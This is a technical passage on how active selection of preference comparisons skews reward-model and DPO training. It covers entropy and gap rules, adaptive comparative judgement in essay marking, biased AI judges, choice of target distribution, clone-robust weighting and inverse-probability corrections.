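The remaining family of rules favors pairs with large gaps in quality. Melikidze and colleagues proposed DeltaUCB, which computes upper and lower confidence bounds for each response's score and picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. They also proposed double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), which randomly draws plausible scores based on the model's uncertainty and pairs the highest-scoring response in one draw with the lowest-scoring response in another. Both rules over-select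 pairs of one strong and one weak response, for which the label is seldom in doubt.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score for whole prompts, the average of $(p - \tfrac12)^2$ over random pairs of responses to the prompt. Suppose half the responses to "How to hack a computer?" are refusals and half are instructions, and the reward model strongly prefers refusals. The half of random pairs that contain one of each contribute about 0.25 and the rest about 0, so the prompt scores about 0.125. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores close to zero because all the answers are alike. Guo and colleagues prove that low-scoring prompts can produce only small updates in DPO, which is a good reason to skip them. But a developer who keeps only the top tenth of prompts will have a dataset with a much larger share of borderline requests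 than users send.

The invented comparisons below illustrate how much the scores can differ. Two networks each predict the probability that the first response wins. The last column shows the larger of the two predicted score gaps, a simple stand-in for DeltaUCB.

| Comparison | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Information gain | Largest predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
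| Unfamiliar subject | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| Clear winner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.9 |

Selecting by entropy doesn't distinguish pairs that split annotators evenly from pairs on subjects unfamiliar to the reward model. Selecting by information gain favors the pairs on unfamiliar subjects, and the gap rule favors pairs in which one response is clearly better.

### When two groups of users want different things

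Suppose a prompt asks about gun control, and one response takes a side while the other lists the arguments. Half of the users prefer the response that takes a side with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. The average over all users is 0.5.

When two responses are equally likely to be preferred, the correct prediction is 0.5. This prediction has the maximum entropy, 0.69 nats, so an entropy rule ranks the comparison highest. More labels do not lower the score, because after 1,000 answers the model still correctly predicts 0.5. The rule therefore keeps selecting every similar comparison left in the pool.

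Under information gain, by contrast, the comparison may score well at first because the networks may disagree about it. After $n$ labels of this kind, the expected gain from another is roughly $1/(2n)$, or 0.005 after 100 labels, so the rule starts to favor other comparisons. The D-optimal score also falls in proportion to $1/n$, though it starts high because $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum. A gap rule ranks the comparison last throughout. This rule has a different weakness, because the labels it collects will mostly be for pairs on which the two groups agree.

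The entropy stays high because the rater's group is unknown. Within either group, it is only 0.33. The difference from the overall entropy of 0.69 is 0.37, which measures how much the rater's group would reveal about the choice. A reward model that reads only prompts and responses cannot use that information, so more labels cannot reduce this uncertainty.

This contrast assumes that the networks agree on 0.5, but real ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty imperfectly. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested such a separation on texts that people had labelled for emotion. Across 23 emotions, the part of the uncertainty that should reflect human disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.56 with actual disagreement, depending on the training labels. A rule that avoids contested comparisons can also produce a lopsided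 dataset. In the same experiments, without a step to keep each batch varied, information gain concentrated on rare emotions and performed badly, while plain entropy still performed well enough.

An entropy rule selects contested comparisons more often, which can also change whose prompts receive labels. In an invented pool of 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 are contested and another 1,000 are near-ties for ordinary reasons, such as two equally good recipes. The developer can afford 1,000 labels. Because both kinds of near-tie have similar entropy, about 500 labels, half the total, go to the contested comparisons, which make up a tenth of the pool.

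Now suppose that politically active users wrote 30% of all the prompts but 60% of the contested ones. They therefore wrote 2,400 of the 9,000 uncontested prompts, or 27%. Of the 1,000 labelled comparisons, about 300 contested and 133 uncontested ones come from these users, so the rule has raised their share from 30% to 43% without using any information about who wrote each prompt.

An entropy rule shifts the mix of prompts. It also shifts the mix of raters when users judge the answers to their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena, but not when hired raters do the labelling. Even with hired raters, the mix of raters matters most on contested comparisons. If 60% of the raters rather than 50% come from the group that likes answers that take a side, the share of all raters who prefer such an answer rises from 50% to 58%. The same change has no effect on a comparison where the groups agree. An entropy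 rule therefore spends much of the budget on labels that are unusually sensitive to who supplies them.

No published study appears to measure which user groups these rules over-select in practice, so the direction of the shift in the example is an assumption. A researcher could test it without much difficulty by replaying each rule on PRISM, which links conversations to the people who wrote them, and comparing the mix of people before and after selection.

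### What near-tie pairing did to essay marks

Examiners tried near-tie pairing on schoolwork well before developers applied it to chatbots, and they found a distortion that the two-group example doesn't show. In comparative judgement, judges choose the better of two essays or portfolios, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each piece. The adaptive version pairs pieces whose scores so far are similar. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial with 357 design portfolios from 17 schools. Its 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The early rounds paired portfolios with equal records, as in a Swiss chess tournament. Later rounds paired portfolios about 0.67 apart on the score scale, which gave the higher-scoring one 2 to 1 odds of winning.

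The result looked excellent. The usual reliability statistic estimates what fraction of the spread in scores is real:

$$R = \frac{S^2 - E^2}{S^2},$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and $E$ is their typical error. The trial had $S$ of almost 3 and $E$ of about 0.67, which gives 0.95, very high for a school examination. But the formula takes the estimated spread at face value. If the pairing method stretches the scores, $S$ rises and so does the reliability.

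*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce reliability above 0.8 from random data, for which the true reliability is zero.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) explains that when two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and the model gives it a very high score because it beat an essay that already had a high score. With enough comparisons such accidents would average out, but in a typical assessment each essay has only a dozen or two. In a Swiss tournament decided by coin tosses, an essay that wins four times has mostly beaten other lucky winners, whereas under random pairing it would have beaten average essays. The fit therefore places it far above the rest.

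This is consistent with the argument that the selection rule drops out of the likelihood. Identical records still give identical estimates, as Hamilton and Tawn point out, but adaptive schedules produce extreme-looking records more often, so the estimates are more biased on average. For example, if someone repeatedly runs an experiment of tossing a fair coin until the third tail, the average fraction of heads is 0.42, not 0.5. Even ignorable selection can therefore leave the fit biased when there are few labels.

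Critics objected that the simulations were unrealistic, so Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran the comparison on real essays from GCSE English, an exam pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners compared 150 essays under an adaptive schedule, with about 14 judgements per essay. Sixteen others compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 judgements per essay. For 20 of the essays, examiners also judged nearly every possible pair.

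The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive study and 0.70 for the random study, while the all-pairs comparisons implied 0.82. Yet the random study's scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. The adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 4.65, compared with 1.77 for random pairing and 1.52 for all the data together, so adaptive pairing had stretched the scale about threefold.

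Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these data with several penalties, which are small adjustments that pull extreme scores towards the middle. The standard penalty on a widely used marking platform adds $0.3\,(1 - 2w/m)$ to the number of wins of an essay that has won $w$ of its $m$ comparisons. This fails under adaptive pairing because nearly every essay wins about half its comparisons. A strong essay that wins 10 of 20 comparisons against strong opponents gets an adjustment of zero. An alternative replaces $w/m$ with the average of the essay's predicted probabilities of beating each other essay. If that average is 0.9, the adjustment is $0.3 \times (1 - 1.8) = -0.24$ wins, which lowers the essay's score.

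| Penalty | Spread, adaptive pairs | Spread, random pairs | Spread, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
| Firth's general bias correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Win ratio, strength 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Average predicted probability, strength 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Average predicted probability, strength 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The penalty based on predicted probabilities does best on the adaptive data. But the strength that suits adaptive pairing shrinks the randomly paired scores too much, so the right setting depends on how adaptive the schedule was. Hamilton and Tawn prefer a bootstrap. They treat the fitted scores as true, simulate the whole adaptive assessment many times, measure how much the new estimates differ from those scores, and subtract the difference. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, this brought the bias close to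 zero. They could not apply it to the GCSE essays because it requires the exact scheduling rule, which was not available.

Software developers made the pairing less adaptive, partly, according to Kimbell, because of a set of International Baccalaureate essays that two panels of judges had ranked separately. Reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The revised software keeps paired items at least 1.5 apart on the score scale and needs at least 15 rounds to produce a reliability figure that should be trusted. Bramley accepted the remedy but asked whether adaptivity was worth having at all, since random pairing needs only a few more rounds. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, note that the statistic can also overstate reliability when raters hold different underlying views of quality, as the two groups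 of users above do.

A reward model's scores could be stretched in the same way, although nobody seems to have measured this. The essay study had about seven judgements per estimated score, whereas fitting a final layer with 4,096 inputs to 10,000 comparisons leaves only 2.4 labels per parameter. However, shared parameters and regularisation both limit extreme scores. Any stretching would matter most in the next stage of training. The trained language model depends on $r/\tau$, so multiplying every score by 3 has the same effect as cutting the penalty for drift to a third. Developers could detect stretching by testing the reward model on held-out, randomly chosen comparisons, where it would be overconfident.

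### An AI judge's errors on the selected comparisons

The discussion so far has assumed unbiased labels. AI judges have systematic biases, which developers may try to correct by calibrating the judge against human labels. Among comparisons where a calibrated judge gives A a 70% chance of winning, people choose A 70% of the time. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection can undo this calibration.

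Write $\delta(z)$ for the judge's probability of preferring the first response in comparison $z$, minus the human probability. As before, $x(z)$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The product $\delta(z)\,x(z)$, averaged over a set of comparisons, measures how strongly the judge's errors push the reward in each feature direction. Let $\rho(z)$ be the number of times more common a comparison is among the selected ones than in the reference set used for calibration. Then

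$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{reference}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[(\rho(z) - 1)\,\delta(z)\,x(z)\big].$$

Errors that cancel in the reference set may not cancel after selection. Suppose people are indifferent to length, and the longer response always has $x = 1$. The judge picks the longer response 60% of the time on coding prompts and 40% of the time on casual prompts. If each type makes up half the reference set, the errors of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ average to zero and the reward model learns no preference for length. If the selection rule raises the share of coding prompts to 80%, $\rho$ is 1.6 for coding and 0.4 for casual, and the average error is $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. The judge then picks the longer response 56% of the time, so a reward model with one length coefficient learns a bonus of 0.24. At $\tau = 0.1$, that bonus makes the trained language model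 about 11 times as likely to give the longer of two otherwise equal responses.

Calibration doesn't even guarantee that the average error starts at zero, since it constrains errors at each level of the judge's confidence and not along each feature. Du and colleagues therefore estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together, from many judge labels and a smaller number of trusted human ones. They also change which comparisons the judge sees, favouring those that give more useful information about the reward, with extra weight on errors that would change the trained language model's behaviour. In the simplest case, with one reward parameter and one bias parameter, the useful information is $a - c^2/d$, where $a$ is the apparent information about the reward, $d$ is the information about the bias, and $c$ is the overlap between them. If a human preference for length and a judge's bias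 towards length would produce the same labels, $c^2/d$ equals $a$ and the judge's labels add no information about the reward.

They tested the rule on 49,635 archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 AI judges, obtaining 256 to 1,024 judge labels alongside 32 to 512 human labels. Each method fitted the labels the same way and differed only in the comparisons it chose. The main measure, proxy regret, is the loss from training a language model on the learned reward instead of on a reward fitted to separate human data.

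| Selection rule | Proxy regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Same criterion, without subtracting the overlap | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Full rule of Du and colleagues | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Subtracting the overlap lowered regret by 29.1%, and the full rule beat D-optimal design by 18.9%. Selecting by entropy did much worse than random selection, and worse than collecting no new labels. One likely reason is that the reward model had only two features. With so few features, many near-ties are pairs whose responses barely differ in either one, so their labels carry little information.

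The accuracy figures barely change, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the difference. The regret figures have a weakness too, because the reference reward is itself a two-feature model. Du and colleagues also found in simulations that their rule can perform worse than the simpler one when there is too little historical data to learn the judge's bias. The case against selecting by entropy looks stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

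### Does choosing comparisons save labels?

These distortions would be easier to accept if active selection reliably saved many labels, but the evidence is mixed. Melikidze and colleagues report some of the largest savings, using about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used each selected dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on four general benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

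| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (widest uncertainty) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely winners) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS (large gap) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.100 |

They treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, selecting pairs for uncertainty did not help the reward model and made the fine-tuned model worse than random pairing did. Selecting for large gaps helped both. But the best fine-tuned model came from a fixed rule that always pairs a large model's response with a small model's and assumes the large model's is better. The rule uses no labels or uncertainty estimates, so much of the benefit for DPO seems to come from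 contrast between the responses rather than adaptive selection. The rule also produced by far the worst reward model.

The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough also comes from DPO results. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the gap rules beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons, about a third fewer, to match the full dataset without active selection.

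Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the candidate responses. Their active rule picked the prompts with the highest output entropy, then the pairs with the largest reward gap. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs in tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, with judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

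The exception was Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness. With random pairs and one of the judges, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 12 points, with a standard deviation of 14, because some training runs collapsed. Active selection limited the drop to 0.4 points but didn't meaningfully improve win rates, so its benefit here was protection against bad runs.

These results may differ partly because the studies chose from different kinds of responses. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 models of very different ability, so a selection rule could pick pairs with large differences in quality that random pairing often missed. Oh and colleagues chose among several attempts by one model, which were probably much more alike. Both studies used AI judges for labels, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues provide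 some support for selecting prompts. They found that DPO on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance beat DPO on the whole set.

There is less evidence from groups of human raters, and it is less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mostly tests its active method on simulated control tasks, with a single simulated rater that always prefers the higher-reward behaviour. With crowd-sourced human labels, no active method in the comparison beat its random counterpart. None of the methods learned those preferences well, so the result may be due to difficult data as much as poor selection.

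The largest measured savings thus come from AI labels, where they are worth the least. For human labels, the financial case depends on the savings carrying over to raters who disagree with each other.

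## Which distribution the reward should represent

Calling a learned reward biased means comparing it with the reward the developer should have obtained. In the railway poll, the standard of comparison was clearly the country's 10,000 adults, but a reward model has no such obvious population. Developers could use their pool as the standard, but its contents may reflect which prompts an earlier project collected and which models were available to answer them. The pool for ActiveUltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from 30 open-weight models, most of which a given developer will never deploy. Weighting the labels to match the pool would correct the skew that the selection rule added but leave any skew already in the pool.

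The choice of target distribution matters when the reward model is misspecified, because each target then has its own best-fitting reward. The same reward can therefore be biased for one target and correct for another.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) splits the distribution behind preference data into three parts: the prompts, the responses to each prompt, and the probability that one response is preferred to another. A target distribution has to specify all three. The third part depends on whose preferences count, which is a separate decision.

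### Four candidates

For a deployed assistant, the natural choice is the distribution of prompts that users send, which developers can estimate from usage logs. An error on a common question then counts for more than an error on a rare one. But this choice doesn't specify which responses to compare.

The reward can represent all response pairs equally. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the voting site, takes this approach to ranking models, by default defining their scores under a uniform distribution over pairs of models, however often the site showed each pair. The scores still depend on which models are on the list. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of the site's votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict, and votes between models from the same lab were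 1.12 times as decisive. If a lab enters five versions of one model, these badly predicted pairs make up more of the average.

**Responses the current policy produces.** The RLHF objective averages the reward over responses from the policy (the language model being trained), so errors on responses the policy would never write do little harm. But the policy changes during training, so the target changes too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies this with a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization, which raises a response's probability according to its average win rate against the sampled responses. With three or more responses, some preferences have a clear order from best to worst, yet sampling alone can put the best response in any position except last. When developers draw most new responses from the latest policy and update it aggressively, training can oscillate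 if preferences are circular, or collapse onto a few responses if they are strongly ordered.

**Prompts weighted by stakes.** The developer multiplies each prompt's share of traffic by a number expressing how much a mistake there would cost.

The choice of distribution also affects how well the final model serves its users. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve with what a training method delivers in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, that ratio can be exponentially large or even unbounded, depending on how developers sample the pairs. Nash learning, a method from Munos and colleagues that doesn't use scores, has a guarantee that holds for any distribution of pairs.

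### Several correct rewards from the same labels

Take again the reward model with a single coefficient $b$ for caution, and split its comparisons by length as well as subject. The developer has bought 100 labels in each of four groups. The cautious response won the following shares:

| | Brief responses | Detailed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts | 20% | 40% |
| Medical prompts | 70% | 90% |

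Averaged over the two lengths, these give the 30% and 80% from the earlier example. As before, $\sigma(b)$ has to equal the average share of choices that went to the cautious response, and the target determines the weights in that average. Suppose that 10% of traffic is medical, that 90% of the pairs the current policy produces are detailed, and that the developer who weights by stakes counts each medical comparison ten times.

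| Target | Weight on medical prompts | Weight on detailed pairs | Cautious share | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels as collected) | 50% | 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| Traffic, both lengths equally | 10% | 50% | 35% | −0.62 |
| Traffic, current policy's lengths | 10% | 90% | 43% | −0.28 |
| Stakes, both lengths equally | 53% | 50% | 56% | +0.25 |
| Stakes, current policy's lengths | 53% | 90% | 64% | +0.59 |

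The coefficients below the first row all come from the same 400 answers, and each is the best fit for its own target. The uncorrected coefficient, +0.20, happens to be close to +0.25, the best fit for one of the stakes targets. A developer who wanted that target would end up further from it by correcting the labels to traffic shares than by leaving them uncorrected.

### Pair weights chosen in advance

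Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, show how to write a target down so that it does not depend on how anyone collected the data. They want to send each prompt to whichever of $K$ language models answers it best. Let $m^{ab}(x)$ be the true probability that a rater prefers model $a$'s answer to model $b$'s on prompt $x$, and $\theta^a(x)$ the score of model $a$. The analyst chooses positive weights $\rho^{ab}(x)$, summing to one over the pairs, that express how much it matters to get each pair right. The target scores are those that satisfy, for every $a$,

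$$\sum_{b \neq a} \rho^{ab}(x)\,\big[\sigma(\theta^a(x)-\theta^b(x)) - m^{ab}(x)\big] = 0.$$

Each bracket is the error in one predicted win probability, and the equation requires each model's weighted errors to sum to zero. It does not include the number of labels per pair. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, any positive weights give the same solution.

An example with circular preferences comes from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Attach its numbers to three descriptions of Paris, which concentrate on romance, art and food. Of all raters, 64% prefer romance to art, 64% prefer art to food, and 55% prefer food to romance. Solving the equation with three sets of weights gives:

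| Weight on romance–art | Weight on romance–food | Weight on art–food | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.43 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0 |

Suppose a selection rule assigned 80% of the labels to the romance–art pair. The ordinary fit then gives the scores in the 80/10/10 row and ranks art below food, although 64% of raters prefer art. A developer who wants all pairs to count equally can estimate each pair's winning share from that pair's labels, put the three shares into the equation with equal weights, and recover the scores 0.24, 0.12 and 0. The extra labels make the romance–art share more precise without giving that pair more weight.

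This direct calculation needs several labels for every pair, which is possible when a leaderboard compares only a handful of models. In most preference datasets, each pair of responses occurs once, so developers have to estimate $m^{ab}(x)$ with a model or weight individual labels. Roy and colleagues use both methods to some extent because their selection rule favours uncertain pairs.

### Near-duplicate responses

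The 20/40/40 weights arise if a second copy of the food description is added and all pairs still count equally. Romance and art are now each compared with food twice, while the pair formed by the two copies gives no information about the other descriptions. Romance loses to food slightly more often than it wins, so its average win rate falls from 54% to 51%. Art usually beats food, so its average rises from 50% to 55%. The fit follows these averages and moves art into first place, even though no rater has changed an opinion.

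Procaccia and colleagues use this case to prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on large scores, is not robust to clones. Developers could merge exact copies before training, but language models seldom repeat themselves word for word, and a near-copy with one adjective changed would remain.

One remedy, the weighted maximum likelihood estimate, weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. A numerical embedding places every response at a point, and a response's weight is the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. In a unit square with responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy's weight is 0.395 and the original's falls to 0.025. Their combined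 weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone.

Training then multiplies the loss on each pair by the product of the two responses' weights. In the Paris example, the two food descriptions would share a weight of one third, and the scores would return to 0.24, 0.12 and 0. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a copy of a response changes the weighted fit by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that raters value similar responses similarly and that the data contain the true win rate for every pair.

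The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o mini as both writer and rater. The model wrote short descriptions of Paris on a set topic, then chose between pairs of them while imitating one of three kinds of visitor. The topics in the original dataset were romance, art and food. A second dataset added "restaurants", a near-copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and they averaged the results of 20 training runs of a small neural network. The ordinary fit gave romance the highest average reward on the original data and art the highest on the data with restaurants. The weighted fit gave each topic about the same reward on both datasets.

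The experiment shows that the effect can occur outside the mathematical derivation, even when each response appears in only one comparison. It does not show how common the effect is, because the researchers told the model which topics to write about and chose visitors whose preferences form a cycle. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that responses might be more evenly spread if the model were simply asked to describe Paris.

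Clone-robust weighting also implies a target distribution, one that gives every region of the response space equal weight. The analyst defines the space and how to measure distance in it. The main experiment used a high-dimensional cube, much of which may correspond to no sensible answer, although a narrower space gave similar results. A developer who wants the reward to represent the current policy's responses should keep all duplicates, because if the policy writes about food half the time, food descriptions should make up half the distribution. The weights also reduce the influence of comparisons between near-copies. Those are the comparisons that matter when a lab is deciding whether a new version of its model is better than the last, and Bakshi and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry scores predict them poorly.

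### Choosing responses to serve the policy

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (*PILAF*, 2025) change which responses raters see, so that fitting the data in the usual way also improves the policy. They start from a mismatch in DPO between the loss developers minimise and the objective they care about, the true reward minus the penalty for drift.

Here $\Delta$ is the score gap between two responses under the current model, and $\Delta^*$ is the true gap. For pairs drawn from the current policy, the objective's gradient weights each pair by $\Delta^* - \Delta$, the error in the score. The log loss weights it by $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta)$, the error in the probability, which shrinks for a given score error as the prediction approaches 0 or 1. If the model's gap is 0 and the true gap is 0.1, the probability is off by 0.025. If the model's gap is 3 and the true gap is 2.9, the score error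 is the same size, but the probability is off by only 0.0047. The log loss therefore gives the second error about a fifth as much weight as the first, while the objective gives them equal weight.

Collecting wide-gap pairs more often compensates for this. For small errors, the probability error is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the score error, where $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Pairs should therefore appear in proportion to

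$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$$

relative to plain sampling from the policy. This is 4 for a gap of 0 and about 22 for a gap of 3, so the wide-gap pair should appear 5.5 times as often. An entropy rule would do the opposite.

Mixing two sampling procedures, one for each part of the sum, produces such pairs. Drawing both responses from the current policy $\pi$ gives the constant 2. Drawing one response from $\pi^+ \propto \pi e^{r}$, which favours high reward, and the other from $\pi^- \propto \pi e^{-r}$, which favours low reward, gives the exponentials. Feng and colleagues prove that, with the right mixture and a weight for each prompt, the gradient of the log loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the objective, apart from an error that depends on the square of $\Delta^*-\Delta$.

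The practical version drops the prompt weights. For each pair, it chooses with equal probability between sampling both responses from the current policy and sampling one from each of the two tilted versions. It approximates the tilted versions token by token, by exaggerating or reducing the difference between the current policy and the original model. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, but the number of labels is unchanged.

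In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned from prompts in the HH-RLHF dataset, and another reward model replaced the human rater. The table shows the results after a second round of data collection and training. The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the drift.

| How the responses were sampled | Reward | Drift (KL) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
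| Best and worst of eight, by implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the original model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. When the policy instead learned from fresh labels at every step, PILAF again had the best objective value (−6.42), followed by the best-and-worst method (−6.77).

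The simulated rater chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so these figures show faster learning when that model is true. They do not cover circular preferences, where no true reward exists for the policy to maximise. PILAF may still help when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model but the language model cannot represent the reward, the problem that *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* identified. The result about gradients allows for an imperfect language model, provided the remaining errors are small, but Feng and colleagues' separate result about statistical precision assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true reward.

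### Emphasising dangerous prompts on purpose

A developer may object that part of the skew in the labels is intentional. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks about a potentially fatal combination of medicines. A safety team might write hundreds of such prompts and pay to have them labeled, because a mistake there is far worse than a mistake in a recipe. Weighting the labels to match traffic would give those prompts almost no influence on the reward model and undo the team's work.

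The objection is a good reason to reject traffic as the target, but not to leave the labels uncorrected, because fitting to uncorrected labels also implies a judgment about stakes, probably one that nobody made. In the caution example, medical prompts are 10% of traffic and 50% of the labels, so an unweighted fit treats a medical comparison as nine times as important as an everyday one. With both lengths counted equally, the learned coefficient changes sign when that factor passes six. Two colleagues who would set the factor at five and at seven therefore disagree about whether the assistant should be rewarded for caution, and they can only discuss that disagreement if someone states the factor explicitly.

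Informativeness scores are also a bad way to set the emphasis. An entropy rule selects near-ties whether or not they are dangerous, and it would skip a lethal request if the reward model predicts, rightly or wrongly, that nearly everyone prefers the refusal. If the developer instead sets a target by multiplying traffic shares by stakes, the emphasis stays the same when the selection rule changes. The developer can then over-sample medical prompts to measure preferences there more precisely, as Pew did with Wyoming, and decide separately how much those preferences should count.

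No set of labels can determine the right factor for stakes. A developer can make the choice of factor matter less by giving the reward model a separate coefficient for medical prompts, as in the earlier example. Strong disagreement over the factor may be a sign that the model lacks a distinction it needs.

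## Inclusion probabilities and inverse-probability weights

After settling on a target, a developer still has labels for comparisons that a selection rule chose for other reasons. To make those labels represent the target, the developer also needs to know how likely the rule was to pick each labelled comparison. The developer can then apply the same correction that the pollster applied to the railway poll. Most of the difficulty is in getting these probabilities, because the usual active learning loop doesn't produce them.

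### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Suppose a pool has $N$ units and unit $i$ has a value $y_i$, such as 1 for a supporter of the railway and 0 for an opponent. The selection procedure picks a random sample $S$, and $\alpha_i$ is the inclusion probability of unit $i$. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, divides each sampled value by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

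$$\hat Y = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\alpha_i}.$$

In the railway poll, each of the 60 northern supporters contributes $1/(1/10) = 10$ and each of the 40 southern ones contributes 90, so the total is 4,200.

To see why this is unbiased, let $I_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ lands in the sample and 0 otherwise. Over repeated draws $I_i$ averages $\alpha_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\alpha_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,\frac{y_i}{\alpha_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

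The proof requires only that the inclusion probabilities be correct and nonzero. It makes no assumption about the values $y_i$, and it holds even if selecting one unit changes another's chance of selection. This kind of correction is design-based because its justification comes from the known randomness of the selection, not from a model of how people answer.

Dividing $\hat Y$ by $N$ gives an estimate of the average, but it can behave oddly. Suppose the pollster had decided on each adult separately, with the same probabilities, and ended up with 90 northerners and 110 southerners. Their weights add up to $900 + 9{,}900 = 10{,}800$. If every adult in the country supported the railway, the estimate would be 108% support. The Hájek estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

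$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} y_i/\alpha_i}{\sum_{i\in S} 1/\alpha_i}.$$

It correctly gives 100% in this case. Because it is a ratio of two random quantities, it has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. It needs the inclusion probabilities only up to a common factor, so a developer can use it knowing that one comparison was five times as likely to be selected as another, without knowing the exact probability of either.

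### Weighting the preference loss

For a reward model, the value attached to each comparison is its log loss. The weighted training loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big].$$

For any fixed parameters $\theta$, the expected value of the weighted loss is the average loss over the whole pool. A misspecified model trained with these weights therefore fits raters' preferences as closely as it can over the pool, rather than over the labelled comparisons. The same weights work for DPO.

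Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$ rescales the loss by a factor that doesn't involve $\theta$. The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek versions therefore give the same fitted reward model, unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters, which makes the scale of the loss matter. The fitted parameters are not exactly unbiased in either version, because the average minimiser of a noisy loss generally differs from the minimiser of the average loss. But they converge on the pool's best fit as labels accumulate, provided no weight grows too large.

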